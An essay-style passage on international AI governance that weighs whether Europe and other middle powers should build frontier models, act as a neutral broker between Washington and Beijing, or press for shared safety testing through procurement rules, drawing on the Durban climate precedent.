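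In an interview that Reed (2026) summarises, Leicht says that countries without frontier models will by default suffer the disruption from AI while receiving little of the benefit. He wants middle powers to prepare, which could include defending themselves against AI-assisted crime and terrorism and trying to prevent an economic collapse if foreign AI replaces much of their workforce. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that the race these countries can win is to adapt frontier AI to their own governments and economies.

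In *Running the Wrong Race*, Orlowski, of the National University of Singapore, criticises the scenario in *Europe 2031*. In that scenario, Europe announces one sovereignty plan after another without building enough, until ASML is its only real leverage and both powers are trying to coerce its leaders. Orlowski agrees that Europe is much better at announcing investments than at making them. But he thinks the scenario accepts Silicon Valley's idea that there is a single race, towards ever more general models, in which Europe can only run faster or give up.

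He argues that Europe should instead build things that others "need, trust, and cannot readily replace". His examples include robotics, energy systems, healthcare and photonics. He doesn't expect all 27 member states to move together. As in the European Space Agency, governments would share some commitments and join optional programmes where they had something to offer. This is more realistic than waiting for unanimity. Most of his examples would strengthen Europe's economy without giving Washington or Beijing any reason to handle dangerous models differently. The exception is AI assurance, the independent checking of AI systems. If insurers and hospitals around the world relied on European testers, a developer would want their approval even if its government did not care.

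### Replies to the critics

Schwab and colleagues answer Leicht by pointing out that middle powers have largely taken his advice already. Most of these countries' rules concern how people use AI within their borders, in banks, courts, elections and government offices. On this evidence, the criticism that they waste their strength regulating foreign laboratories applies mainly to the EU.

His point about the "European-style" label is also weaker than it looks. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, so the association with Brussels has not stopped Americans from regulating their own companies. But he is right about the federal government, which has repeatedly rejected international proposals.

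Leicht writes far more about Washington than about Beijing. Chinese companies also need foreign customers and foreign machines, and they cannot ask the White House to protect them from the Commission. European pressure on China might therefore meet less resistance from Washington, the government Europe depends on most. But that pressure would be one-sided, and China could respond by withholding raw materials.

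Forethought and Leicht both want middle powers to be stronger, but they disagree about how to use that strength. Forethought would use it to set conditions on the most advanced AI, whereas Leicht would have governments pursue their national interest and see where that leads. He allows that middle powers in a strong position might one day influence AI development and become a "third center of gravity".

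Europe may not become a third pole soon enough. The EU's first large computing centres should open around mid-2028, according to Brookings, and Noetra does not expect its main model for robots until about 2030. If the most dangerous models arrive before then, Europe will have to manage with the strength it has now. This is a reason not to rely on a future third pole, and it applies to the supporters of pressure as much as to Leicht.

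### Power and neutrality

If Europe became a third pole, it would find some of a broker's work harder. An ally of one side can still mediate, but a third pole has its own interests in the terms of an agreement, and these may conflict with the interests of both sides.

Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed that nobody should train a model above a certain size until testing had improved. American and Chinese companies would already have models near that limit. As a broker, Europe would help with the wording and perhaps suggest how to measure size. But if Europe were a third pole and had just spent several hundred billion euros on catching up, it would see the limit as a rule that kept it permanently in third place. Its leaders would probably refuse to sign or demand an exception, for much the same reason that Chinese officials distrust American proposals for a slowdown.

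The United States and China would also worry about what Europe might do while they held back, which would make restraint even harder than it is between two rivals. Leicht says some safety advocates have been reluctant to support European frontier models for this reason, which he calls a bad one. The concern is sound, but his view may be right as political advice to Europeans, since few voters want their continent to stay behind for the good of the world.

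It applies much less to a Europe whose power came from testing, machines and public purchasing. Washington and Beijing would not have to fear that such a Europe might overtake them, though they might still suspect its motives. For example, they would always ask whether a European proposal on chip factories was good for ASML.

Europe's weakness makes it hard to overcome American opposition. The United States turned down France's proposed G7 safety group in the autumn, and France could do nothing to make it reconsider. Even an independent coalition might provoke Washington without having the power to resist it. Brookings notes that the State Department's draft warning against "duplicative" initiatives could apply to a group of middle powers with no connection to Beijing.

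How much power a European broker needs depends on the job. Oman hosted secret talks between Washington and Tehran without being able to threaten either of them, and a Swiss specialist could examine an AI laboratory's logs, also without being able to threaten either side. Having its own frontier model would not make either job easier for Europe. Europe would need power to make a reluctant government accept a limit, but that is also the job in which it would look least neutral.

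### Whether a "leadiator" can do both

The obvious precedent for combining the roles is the 2011 Durban climate conference, where the EU acted as a "leadiator", both leader and mediator. There it could offer to extend its own obligations under the Kyoto Protocol.

Europe has few frontier models to restrain, so it would need to offer something else. The EU could make a modest offer by requiring any developer that trained a model at the new computing centres to admit outside testers and report intrusions within 72 hours. The rule would burden European companies first, which would make it harder for Washington to describe it as an attack on American business.

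The coalition could come from the 11 jurisdictions that can already evaluate models. Its members might agree to buy AI only from suppliers that provide the results of a common safety test. Leicht, cited by Schwab and colleagues, distinguishes conditions that require evidence, like this one, from conditions that favour domestic suppliers. A requirement for evidence treats American, Chinese and European companies alike, and Japan's government already has a purchasing guideline of this sort. In the game above, the requirement would be a small penalty on both sides. It would be smaller for China than for the United States because these governments are unlikely to buy much Chinese AI for sensitive work.

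The Durban example is also awkward for supporters of a European pole because the United States and China later settled their main climate bargain without Europe. A leadiator on AI could bring other countries into such a bargain afterwards, as Europeans did in Paris, or keep the common test in use if relations between the two powers broke down. Nothing in the climate record suggests that it could make the United States or China accept a limit they didn't want.

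Europeans could reduce the conflict between acting as a broker and acting as a third pole by dividing the roles between the Commission and Switzerland. The Commission would bargain over the EU market and organise the coalition, while Switzerland would host confidential talks and supply specialists. Schwab and colleagues found only one Swiss document on general-purpose AI, and it contains only a prohibition, so the Swiss have hardly any rules to defend. American and Chinese officials might still wonder whether Switzerland was working for the EU, but they would find that easier to accept than a mediator that could fine the companies whose mistakes it was investigating.
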